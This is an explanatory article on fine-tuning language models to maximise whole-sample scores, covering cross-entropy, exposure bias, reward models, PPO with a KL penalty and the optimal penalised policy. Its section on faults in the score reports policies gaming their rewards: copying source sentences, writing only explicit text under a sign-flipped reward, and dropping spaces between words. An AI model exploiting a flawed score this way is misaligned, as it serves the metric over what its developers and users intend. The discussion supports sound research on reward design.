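# Tuning language models to maximise a score on whole samples, compared with token-level fine-tuning

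## Next-token training and scores for whole samples

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To generate text, a computer draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a marker that ends the output. The complete output for one prompt is called a sample.

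Developers adjust a language model in two main ways, and modern training pipelines use both. The first is to take existing text and raise the probability of each of its tokens. The second is to have the model generate samples, give each finished sample a single number (the whole-sample score), and change the token probabilities so that high scores become more common. The score may come from a human rater, a second model that predicts human ratings, a test suite or a formula. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes fine-tuning on example answers as a per-token update, and tuning on human feedback as a response-level update that teaches the model which responses to avoid as well as which to imitate.

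### The loss on each token

A model that gives probabilities to tokens also gives them to whole samples, by the chain rule of probability. For a prompt $x$ and a sample $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Training*, illustrate this with the words "This is a sentence". Suppose the model gives those four words the probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, each in the light of the words before it. The whole sentence then has probability 0.001.

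Standard training makes the texts in a data set as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the negative logarithm of their probability, which turns the product into a sum with one term per token:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. For the four words above, the terms are 2.30, 0.69, 0.92 and 3.00. The last word contributes most because the model gave it the lowest probability. Pretraining uses this loss on vast amounts of text. Supervised fine-tuning differs only in the text, which consists of demonstrations (prompts paired with answers worth copying).

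During training, the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ that the model conditions on always come from the demonstration, a practice called teacher forcing. If the model would have written "This was", the training program still supplies "This is" before the model predicts the third word.

### Where the loss and the quality of the output part ways

The cross-entropy at a position depends only on the probability that the model gave to the demonstration's token, not on how it distributed the rest. If the demonstration reads "The company bought the factory", a model that gives 0.3 to "bought" and 0.7 to "purchased" has a loss of 1.20 at that word. The loss is the same if the 0.7 goes to "sold" instead, although the model will then state the reverse of the truth seven times in ten. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) argued that maximum likelihood training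 of summarisation models does not distinguish invented facts from an unlucky choice of synonym, and that it also pushes the model to imitate the poor demonstrations in the data.

An unlimited network trained on unlimited data would rarely write "sold" for "bought", because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the people who wrote the text, and they rarely make that mistake. A finite network cannot match those probabilities everywhere, and cross-entropy does not direct its capacity towards avoiding harmful errors. Even a perfect match would only reproduce the writers' average quality.

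Teacher forcing creates a separate problem because demonstrations supply the earlier tokens only during training. Afterwards, the model continues from its own output, including any mistakes, and may reach contexts unlike any in its training text. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) applied a bound from imitation learning, which studies systems that learn by copying an expert. If the average error per token on correct contexts is $\epsilon$, the total over $T$ generated tokens lies between $T\epsilon$, when mistakes do not lead to further mistakes, and $T^2\epsilon$ in the worst case. They had a small GPT-2 model continue Wikipedia passages up to 512 tokens and measured its divergence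 from another GPT-2 they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia. The accumulated error grew almost quadratically. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, it ended 61 per cent above the level without accumulation, and with ordinary sampling it ended 39 per cent above.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reached nearly the opposite view in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They had a transformer continue either real Wikipedia text or its own text. If exposure bias were severe, the real openings should have produced better continuations, and the advantage should have grown with the length of the opening. They measured quality with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a text shares with reference texts. The ratio of the score after real openings to the score after the model's own openings stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for openings of 20 to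 60 tokens. The ratio rose to between 1.06 and 1.10 when they compared real openings with shuffled ones, so a bad context does lower quality, but the model's own text was not bad enough to have much effect.

Neither measure is very good. BLEU is crude on a short continuation, and the reference model that Arora and colleagues used is itself a model of ordinary text, so its probabilities in odd contexts are hard to interpret. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) identifies the condition that probably determines whether errors build up with length. If some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data, next-token training avoids the build-up. For any quality score between 0 and 1, the trained model's average then falls short of the data's average by an amount that shrinks with more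 data and does not depend on length. If no setting reproduces the distribution, the error can grow with length even though a good setting exists, and any objective that adds up token-by-token losses has this weakness. A small model that learns to imitate a larger one is a natural example of a network that cannot reproduce its target distribution. In that setting, *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) found that the gap between error under teacher forcing and error in free generation widened as outputs grew longer.

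Larger, more recent models show something similar across the turns of a conversation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words and integers and asked them to keep a running sum as new words arrived. Even at a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per step, only half the runs would be free of mistakes after about 69 steps, and the models' accuracy per step declined. When the researchers put wrong answers into the conversation history, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. This effect persisted in larger models but not in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, although the comparison cannot show whether their training or the extra text made the difference. The compounding of errors is also easy to overstate. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that drawing several answers to one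 question and taking the most common improves accuracy on reasoning problems, which would not happen if every mistake spread uniformly through the rest of the output.

Exposure bias is real, but its effect varies, and on its own it is a rather weak reason to give up the token-level loss. A stronger reason is that many qualities belong only to the complete text, such as whether a proof is valid, a summary is faithful to its source, or a program passes its tests. Two programs can differ by one character in a loop condition and have almost the same cross-entropy, even though only one of them works. Yang and colleagues make the same point about human preferences, which exist only once there are two finished texts to compare.

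Exposure bias and the lack of a whole-sentence score need separate treatment, as one early remedy for exposure bias shows. Data as Demonstrator, which Ranzato and colleagues used as a baseline, sometimes feeds the model its own previous word during training but still takes the target from the same position in the demonstration. If the demonstration is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk", the target for the next word is "walk" again. The model now trains on its own output, but the loss still doesn't score the sentence as a whole.

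### The expected score as an objective

The alternative is to make the score itself the objective. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of sample $y$ on prompt $x$. The quantity to maximise is the average score of the samples that the model generates:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y).$$

Cross-entropy training averages a loss over texts from a data set, while training on whole-sample scores averages the score over the model's own samples, which change as the model changes. The second method doesn't need demonstrations, as long as something can score the output.

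*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the sum with a toy example in which a sentence has only three possible translations, with scores of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected score of 0.50. If the probabilities change to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the expected score rises to 0.83. Training on $J$ shifts probability towards the better candidates, and how much a candidate's probability rises or falls depends on its score.

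Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, requires the derivative of the objective with respect to each parameter. Computing this is routine for cross-entropy. For a score on a generated sample, the chain of derivatives breaks where tokens are drawn, because tokens are discrete. A small change in a parameter may move the probability of "bought" from 0.300 to 0.301, but the drawn token either stays the same or changes to another. The chain may also break at the score, if it is a black box such as a rater's mark or a test suite's pass, which has no derivative with respect to the words.

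The expected score is smooth in $\theta$ all the same, because the parameters enter only through the probabilities. For one prompt,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{y} r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

and the score appears as a plain multiplier that nobody has to differentiate. The obstacle is the length of the sum. With a vocabulary of ten thousand words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, the sizes that Ranzato and colleagues had in mind, it has between $10^{40}$ and $10^{120}$ terms. Policy-gradient algorithms estimate it from a few samples.

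### Policy, reference model, KL divergence

Much of the vocabulary for this kind of tuning comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the policy is the model itself. For example, the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.95 after "The capital of France is". The reward is the score for the whole sample.

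The reference model is a frozen copy of the model, made before the tuning. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a model on human-written summaries, then kept that version as the reference while they tuned a copy of it for higher scores.

The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

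The divergence is zero when the tuned policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. If the reference model answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the tuned policy answers "yes" nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the log-ratio in this formula from the score. They wrote that this penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its samples close to those their scoring model was trained on.

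Training is on-policy when the samples come from the current policy, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere. A model that writes eight solutions to a problem and immediately learns from their scores trains on-policy. It trains off-policy if it learns from textbook solutions or from solutions that last week's version wrote. Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations is off-policy in this sense. Researchers who work on human preferences use the terms more loosely. Lambert notes that "on-policy" can then include samples from the same model just before preference tuning began.

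### Origins in machine translation

Machine translation researchers had tuned systems directly for evaluation metrics before neural networks dominated the field. Shen and colleagues trace their method to work by Franz Och in 2003 and by David Smith and Jason Eisner in 2006. Two papers at the end of 2015 applied the idea to neural networks that generate text word by word.

Ranzato and colleagues, at Facebook, built on REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992. REINFORCE never converged in reasonable time when started from random parameters, because a random policy over ten thousand words almost never produces a sentence worth rewarding. They therefore trained the model with cross-entropy first. Next they kept cross-entropy for all but the last two or three words of each sentence and trained those words on the score of the full output. They then extended the scored part backwards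 in steps until it covered the whole sentence. They tested this procedure, called MIXER, on headline writing, German–English translation and image captions. The score was BLEU for translation and captions and ROUGE-2 for headlines. ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's word pairs that the output recovers.

| Training method | Headlines | Translation | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 13.01 | 17.74 | 27.8 |
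| Data as Demonstrator | 12.18 | 20.12 | 28.16 |
| MIXER | 16.22 | 20.73 | 29.16 |

In translation, Data as Demonstrator achieved most of the gain without using a sentence-level score. Headline generation gives better evidence that the score itself helps, because Data as Demonstrator did worse than plain cross-entropy there. The gain can also be specific to the score used in training. Headline models tuned for ROUGE-2 reached a BLEU of 5.80, below the cross-entropy model's 8.16, while models tuned for BLEU reached 9.32.

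Shen and colleagues trained translation models to minimise expected loss ("risk"), usually with negative sentence-level BLEU as the loss. They could not sum over all possible translations, so they drew up to 100 from the model (MIXER used one at a time), added the human reference, rescaled the probabilities within this set and computed the expectation over it exactly. Starting from a model already trained with cross-entropy, their method raised BLEU by up to 7.20 points on Chinese–English test sets, but only from 29.88 to 31.30 on English–French and from 16.45 to 18.02 on English–German. They suspected that Chinese–English gained more because each sentence had four reference translations instead of one, and because the two languages differ more.

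Two people also compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which system had produced which. Both judged the tuned system's translation better in a little over half the pairs and worse in a little under a quarter. The test was small, but it did not rely on BLEU. In one published example, the cross-entropy system turned "two senate foreign affairs policy assistants" into a "chinese foreign office assistant", repeating a word from earlier in the sentence and leaving out the senate. The tuned system got the phrase right.

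Within a year, a team from Nara and Carnegie Mellon used the method in *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016), drawing 20 samples per sentence. In all this work, the score came from a formula that compared the output with a human reference. Stiennon and colleagues replaced the formula with a model trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries, citing ROUGE's poor agreement with human judgement.

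## Where the score comes from and how sampling is tuned to it

From 2019, researchers at the AI company OpenAI tuned language models to maximise a score learned from people's choices between samples. Their method combines two largely independent ideas. The first is to collect people's comparisons of samples and learn their preferences from them, which is ordinary supervised learning on an unusual kind of data. The second is to tune a model's sampling so that its outputs score highly. This score can be any function that assigns a number to a whole sample, whether or not it reflects human preferences.

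The reward model, a network that predicts people's choices, is the only link between the human comparisons and the tuning. It also makes combining them practical. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 human comparisons, but each of their tuning runs needed scores for a million samples, which the reward model supplied.

### An experiment with a known score

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first tried their method on a task with a known score. They trained a small GPT-2 model to continue book excerpts in a positive tone, as scored by a classifier they had trained to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones. Some runs used the classifier's score directly as the reward for reinforcement learning. In the others, a simulated labeller picked whichever continuation the classifier rated highest, and a reward model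 trained on those picks supplied the reward. With 20,000 to 60,000 picks, the runs that used a reward model reached nearly the same classifier score as those that used the classifier directly. A reward model can therefore recover a usable score from choices alone, at least when the choices are perfectly consistent.

The researchers then hired people to choose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations, and tuned a larger GPT-2 on 5,000 such choices. Labellers preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time, and to those of a model tuned to the review classifier's score 77 per cent of the time. The researchers used the same tuning algorithm for both models, so the difference probably came from the score, since cheerful passages in novels read differently from positive reviews.

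### From samples to a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Their dataset contained 123,169 posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by the original poster. They first fine-tuned a pretrained model on these summaries with the usual cross-entropy loss.

They then drew summaries from this supervised model and other versions of it, and paired them with one another or with summaries the posters had written. About 80 contractors judged the pairs. Before reading the post, the contractors wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed after reading it. Then they read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were.

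The reason for asking for comparisons is practical. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues had found that people struggled to give consistent marks on an absolute scale. (Labellers could also mark individual bad tokens, which would remove much of the need for a whole-sample score.)

The reward model starts as a copy of the supervised model, with a new output layer that produces one number for the whole summary instead of probabilities for the next token. To train it, the researchers needed a rule that connects two such numbers to one choice. The usual rule, which Lambert derives step by step, is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. If each strength is the exponential of a score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, dividing top and bottom by $p_i$ gives

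$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the scores, written $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$ for short. Training maximises the probability of the choices that the labellers made. If $y_c$ is the summary a labeller chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected, the loss on that pair is

$$L(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big),$$

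where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. Suppose the reward model scores one summary two points above the other. It then predicts that a labeller will choose the higher-scoring one 88 per cent of the time. If the labeller does, the loss is 0.13. If the labeller chooses the other, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores closer together.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the posters' own summaries averaged zero.

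They also checked what their reward models had learned. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the correct version higher 97 per cent of the time. When labellers made small improvements to summaries, it scored the improved version higher 83 per cent of the time, and a separate group of people preferred that version 84 per cent of the time. But its scores were biased towards longer summaries even before any policy was tuned to them. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored the better version higher only 63 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 76 per cent of the time.

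### From the reward model to a tuned policy

The policy also starts as a copy of the supervised model. It writes a summary of a post, the reward model scores the finished text, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the token probabilities. The quantity it maximises is the score minus the penalty for straying from the reference model:

$$R(x, y) = r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

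with $\beta = 0.05$ in the main runs.

The policy chooses one token at a time, but the reward model scores only the complete summary. Another network, the value model, therefore uses the unfinished summary to estimate what reward the finished one will earn. Ziegler and colleagues let the policy and the value model share parameters. Stiennon and colleagues separated them, because early updates to the value estimates could damage what the policy had learned in pretraining, and the separate networks reached higher rewards. Separating them takes more memory, since the procedure now involves a policy, a value model, a reward model and a reference model. Tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days.

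The reward model stayed fixed during each run. Between runs, the researchers could collect comparisons of the new policy's samples, retrain the reward model and start again. Ziegler and colleagues had instead collected labels while the policy was training. For summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy about two times in three over one trained with labels on only the original model's samples. For continuations in a given style, collecting labels during training made no difference. But a bug in any part of the combined system broke all of it, and bad labels often entered the training data before anyone noticed. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting labels in large batches, and Stiennon and colleagues did so.

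### The human evaluations

Labellers compared each model's summaries with those written by the original posters. They preferred the summaries of the feedback-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters 61 per cent of the time, and those of a supervised model about ten times as large (12 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work) 43 per cent of the time. For the feedback-tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was 70 per cent.

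Part of this gain came from length, because labellers preferred longer summaries and the tuned models wrote close to the permitted maximum. A statistical correction for length lowered the 70 per cent to 65, and length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback-tuned and supervised models of that size. On a seven-point scale for overall quality, the larger tuned model's summaries received the top score 45 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for its supervised counterpart and 23 per cent for the posters' summaries. The tuned model also did well on news articles, though it was not fine-tuned on them. It nearly matched a model of the same size trained on news summaries, and its own summaries were about half as long.

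It is hard to tell how much of this advantage comes from the training objective. The supervised models learned from whatever Reddit users had written, whereas the feedback-tuned models also drew on thousands of hours of work by trained contractors. For a fair comparison, contractors would spend the same hours writing good demonstrations, and a model would be fine-tuned on those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this but found the experiment too expensive.

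### Labellers as both source and judge

The same pool of labellers supplied the training comparisons and judged the final outputs. A model tuned to a group's choices should please that group more than one that wasn't, even if its outputs are no better by any other standard. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of evaluation "perilous", and their own summaries are an example of the problem.

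The summarisation model described in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) beat the human-written summaries in 96 per cent of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84 per cent on news articles. Yet it mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit and 98 per cent on news. Labellers even preferred the source's first three sentences, copied unchanged, to the human-written summary. The researchers did not share this preference, and they give a likely explanation for it. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and someone in a hurry can check for copied sentences much faster than for errors. Copying did keep the summaries truthful. The researchers found 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from the supervised model.

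Stiennon and colleagues responded by training the labellers, answering their questions in a chat room and dismissing those who performed worst. In the main evaluation, labellers agreed with the researchers 73 per cent of the time, as often as they agreed with one another. This agreement makes another hidden shortcut like copying unlikely, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the researchers had taught the labellers to share their standards.

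*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) provided a better test. It applied the method to GPT-3, a much larger model, and to a wide range of written instructions. The researchers hired a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data and had not gone through the screening test. This group preferred the tuned models to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. The researchers also split the original labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the unseen group's choices with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups used in training, so most of what they had learned was not peculiar to individual labellers.

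The same experiment had a stronger supervised baseline, trained on demonstrations the contractors had written. Labellers still preferred the feedback-tuned model 73 per cent of the time. However, the two methods had unequal amounts of data, with demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000. Both groups of labellers also came from the same hiring firms.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the Reddit pipeline with openly available models and used GPT-3.5, another OpenAI language model, as the judge. It preferred the summaries of their best model, with 6.9 billion parameters, to the posters' summaries nearly 80 per cent of the time, and the tuned models beat the supervised ones at every summary length. Their reward model still learned from the original labellers' comparisons, and a language model has its own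 biases as a judge. But the gain has now held with different labellers and with a different judge, so it is unlikely to be just an effect of who judged the summaries. Ouyang and colleagues say that more work is needed on whether people from very different backgrounds would agree.

### Each half without the other

Tuning to a score doesn't require preferences between samples. The translation systems of 2015 learned from BLEU, and the review classifier gives a learned score without preferences. A more recent source is the verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the output, so no reward model is needed. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, the program extracts the final answer from the sample and gives 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. For a programming task, it runs the code against a set of tests.

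*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly published language models, introduced a training stage of this kind under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". It was a small final run on roughly 10,000 prompts, according to Lambert, and was meant to improve skills such as mathematics without making the models worse at others. Checking answers measures what the developer wants more closely than a BLEU score does, but still incompletely. A sample can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a program can pass its tests but fail on a case they leave out.

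Some reward models don't learn from preferences. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from solutions marked right or wrong and estimate at each token how likely the solution is to reach the right answer. Process reward models learn from marks on each step, so they can penalise a bad step even if it leads to the right answer.

Developers can also use preferences without reinforcement learning. They can draw $n$ samples, score them all with a reward model and return the best, which leaves the policy unchanged. Or they can train the policy directly on the recorded pairs, with no separate reward model and no new samples, as in direct preference optimisation. Huang and colleagues trained models this way on the same Reddit comparisons.

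| Source of the score | Reinforcement learning | Best of $n$ samples | Loss on recorded pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Ziegler and colleagues; Stiennon and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
| Overlap with a reference text | Ranzato and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | – |
| Classifier of reviews | Ziegler and colleagues | – | – |
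| Tests or checked answers | *Tulu 3* | – | – |

The empty cells are possible too. One program that passes its tests and another that fails them make a recorded pair, for instance.

### Faults in the score and faults in the search

The score and the tuning can fail separately, so a developer with a disappointing model can check which is at fault. The score is at fault if bad samples get high scores, and the tuning is at fault if samples get low scores when much higher ones are achievable. The two problems need different fixes, and stronger tuning worsens the effects of a bad score.

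The summaries copied text because of a fault in the score that came from the labellers' choices. The reward model had learned those choices well, and the policy learned to produce what the reward model scored highly. OpenAI reports a more extreme accident in the same project, in which a code change reversed the sign of the reward and also altered the penalty so that the text stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the policy soon learned to maximise the reversed score by writing nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when it had finished.

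Huang and colleagues reported a less obvious case, in which two runs of their smallest model, with a billion parameters, achieved higher penalised rewards than the others, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the posters' less than 20 per cent of the time. The policy was leaving out the spaces between words. The reward models of that size were already suspect because they agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 per cent of pairs, compared with 73 and 77 per cent for the larger ones.

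Faults in the search are easiest to prove when the score is known. In the review-classifier experiment, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the highest average score any policy could reach at a given distance from the original model. After two million samples, their policies still scored well below that maximum, and longer training closed most of the gap. Stiennon and colleagues got lower rewards when the policy and value model shared parameters. This was also a fault in the search, because the score was the same whether or not the two shared parameters.

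When the true score is unknown, one can fix either the score or the search method and vary the other. Stiennon and colleagues first fixed the search, always taking the best of $n$ samples from the same supervised model, and varied the score. With ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller $n$ and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models. They then fixed the reward model and compared best-of-$n$ with reinforcement learning. When the two methods reached the same average reward, labellers judged the summaries to be of similar quality. In this task, the choice of score therefore mattered more than the search method.

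The score and the tuning are not fully separate, because tuning changes the samples to be scored. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57 per cent of pairs of samples from the supervised models, but on only about 50 per cent of pairs from the feedback-tuned model, which is no better than chance. The reward models still agreed with labellers on 62 per cent of the feedback-tuned model's pairs. Accuracy measured before tuning can therefore be too optimistic, and a developer needs new judgements of the tuned model's own samples to check whether the score still works.

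### Several scores in one pipeline

Current training pipelines combine several kinds of score. As of 2026, according to Lambert, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training after pretraining, and their developers have not published the full process. Some developers train separate specialised models and merge their parameters into one, as Cohere did for Command A.

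*Tulu 3* dates from 2024 but is still a useful, fully open example. Its recipe trains on demonstrations, then preferences, then verifiable rewards, with each stage starting from the previous stage's model. Preferences cover qualities that no program can check, such as tone and helpfulness, and verifiable rewards then improve skills that have a right answer. Lambert notes that researchers now regard this small last stage as a forerunner of reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1.

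Developers can also mix objectives within a single stage. Ouyang and colleagues found that tuning to their reward model made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. They combined the updates from the reward model with updates from a token-level loss, which raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text. This recovered much of the lost performance, and labellers liked the outputs about as much as before.

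## The distribution that maximising a score asks for

The best policy has an exact formula, which gives the result of a perfect search with any algorithm. A tuning run may stop before it reaches that policy, as Ziegler and colleagues' runs did.

The simplest objective is the expected score alone. This is an average of the samples' scores weighted by their probabilities, so it reaches its maximum only when all the probability is on samples with the top score. The best policy therefore always writes the top-scoring sample, even if the next best scores only 0.001 less. If several samples share the top score, any division of the probability among them is equally good. For example, when a program marks proofs right or wrong, a policy that always writes the same correct proof gets the same expected score as one that writes a hundred different correct proofs.

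This result does not depend on the reference model. If a reward model gives its highest score to a string of nonsense, the best policy outputs that string every time, however improbable it was before tuning.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

Averaging Stiennon and colleagues' penalised score over the policy's samples, and leaving out the prompt $x$ for brevity, gives the objective

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

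The policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Each sample's new probability is its reference probability times $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, divided by the total $Z$ of these products so that the probabilities sum to one.

The proof takes two steps. Solving the formula for the score gives $r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel and leaves

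$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so the objective is highest there. The proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution over samples, which a real network can only approximate.

Adding a constant to every score leaves the penalised optimum unchanged, because the resulting factor also appears in $Z$ and cancels. This suits reward models trained on comparisons, whose scores have no fixed zero. A sample that the reference model could never produce keeps a probability of zero. For any two other samples, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds between them by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their scores. A large $\beta$ leaves the reference model almost unchanged, and a very small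 one gives nearly the same result as maximising the score alone. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, a gap of one point multiplies the odds by about 485 million. The penalty at that setting therefore permits very large departures from the reference model, though how far training moves the model also depends on when it stops.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and renormalises. The reference model is the prior, and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ acts as the likelihood. The evidence could be approval from a judge who approves each sample with probability $e^{(r(y) - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the top score. If the reference model writes the samples, those that the judge approves follow exactly the distribution $\pi^*$. Tuning with a KL penalty then amounts to fitting a policy to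 this updated distribution, which statisticians call variational inference.

On this reading the penalty is part of the goal, since without it there would be no prior to update. But the update is only as good as the evidence, so a judge that approves nonsense would make nonsense more likely.

### A two-token example

In a small example, a reference model produces samples of two tokens. The first token is a with probability 0.4 and b with probability 0.6. Only one token can follow a, but three equally likely tokens can follow b, so each sample that begins with b has probability 0.2. One of these three samples scores 1, and all other samples score 0.

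At $\beta = 0.5$, the successful sample has weight $0.2 \times e^{2} = 1.48$. The other weights stay at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so $Z$ is 2.28. Dividing by $Z$ raises the successful sample's probability from 0.20 to 0.65, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.47 nats. The imaginary judge gives the same result. He approves the successful sample every time and each of the others 13.5 per cent of the time, so he approves 31 per cent of the reference model's samples, and 65 per cent of those are the successful one.

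A policy that always writes the successful sample has an expected score of 1, but it is 1.61 nats from the reference model, so its penalised score is only 0.195. The untuned model's penalised score is 0.20, and the optimal policy's is 0.41.

The probability that the sample begins with b has risen from 0.60 to 0.82, even though the first token has no score of its own. To see where the increase comes from, let $s$ be the beginning of a sample and add up $\pi^*$ over every sample that starts with it. The sum is

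$$\pi^*(s) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\, V(s)}{Z}, \qquad V(s) = \sum_{c} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c \mid s)\, e^{r(sc)/\beta},$$

where $c$ runs over all the ways to finish the sample. $V(s)$ is thus the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's own continuations of $s$. The probability of a next token $v$ is the ratio of two such sums:

$$\pi^*(v \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s)\, \frac{V(sv)}{V(s)}.$$

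Tuning therefore multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of $V$ after that token to $V$ before it. In the example, $V$ is 1 after a and $(7.39 + 1 + 1)/3 = 3.13$ after b. Before the first token, it equals $Z$, or 2.28. The probability of b is multiplied by 1.37 and rises from 0.60 to 0.82, while the probability of a is multiplied by 0.44 and falls from 0.40 to 0.18.

Because $V$ averages exponentials, one excellent continuation raises it more than several fair ones. If all three continuations of b had scored 1/3, the mean score after b would have been the same, but the probability of b would have risen only to 0.75.

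### Normalising once or at every token

The optimum divides by the same number, $Z$, for every sample. Suppose that a developer instead applied the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ at the second token, where the score becomes known, and renormalised there. The probability of b's successful continuation would rise from 1/3 to 0.79, but the probability of b would stay at 0.60, because renormalising after b removes the extra weight that this continuation had brought. The successful sample would therefore reach a probability of only 0.47.

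The same difference separates two ways of making a model's output more predictable without an outside score. Developers commonly lower the sampling temperature to $1/\alpha$, with $\alpha > 1$, which raises every next-token probability to the power $\alpha$ and renormalises at each token. They can instead raise the probability of each whole sample to the power $\alpha$ and renormalise once, which gives the power distribution. This is a special case of the penalised optimum, in which the score is the reference model's log-probability and $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$.

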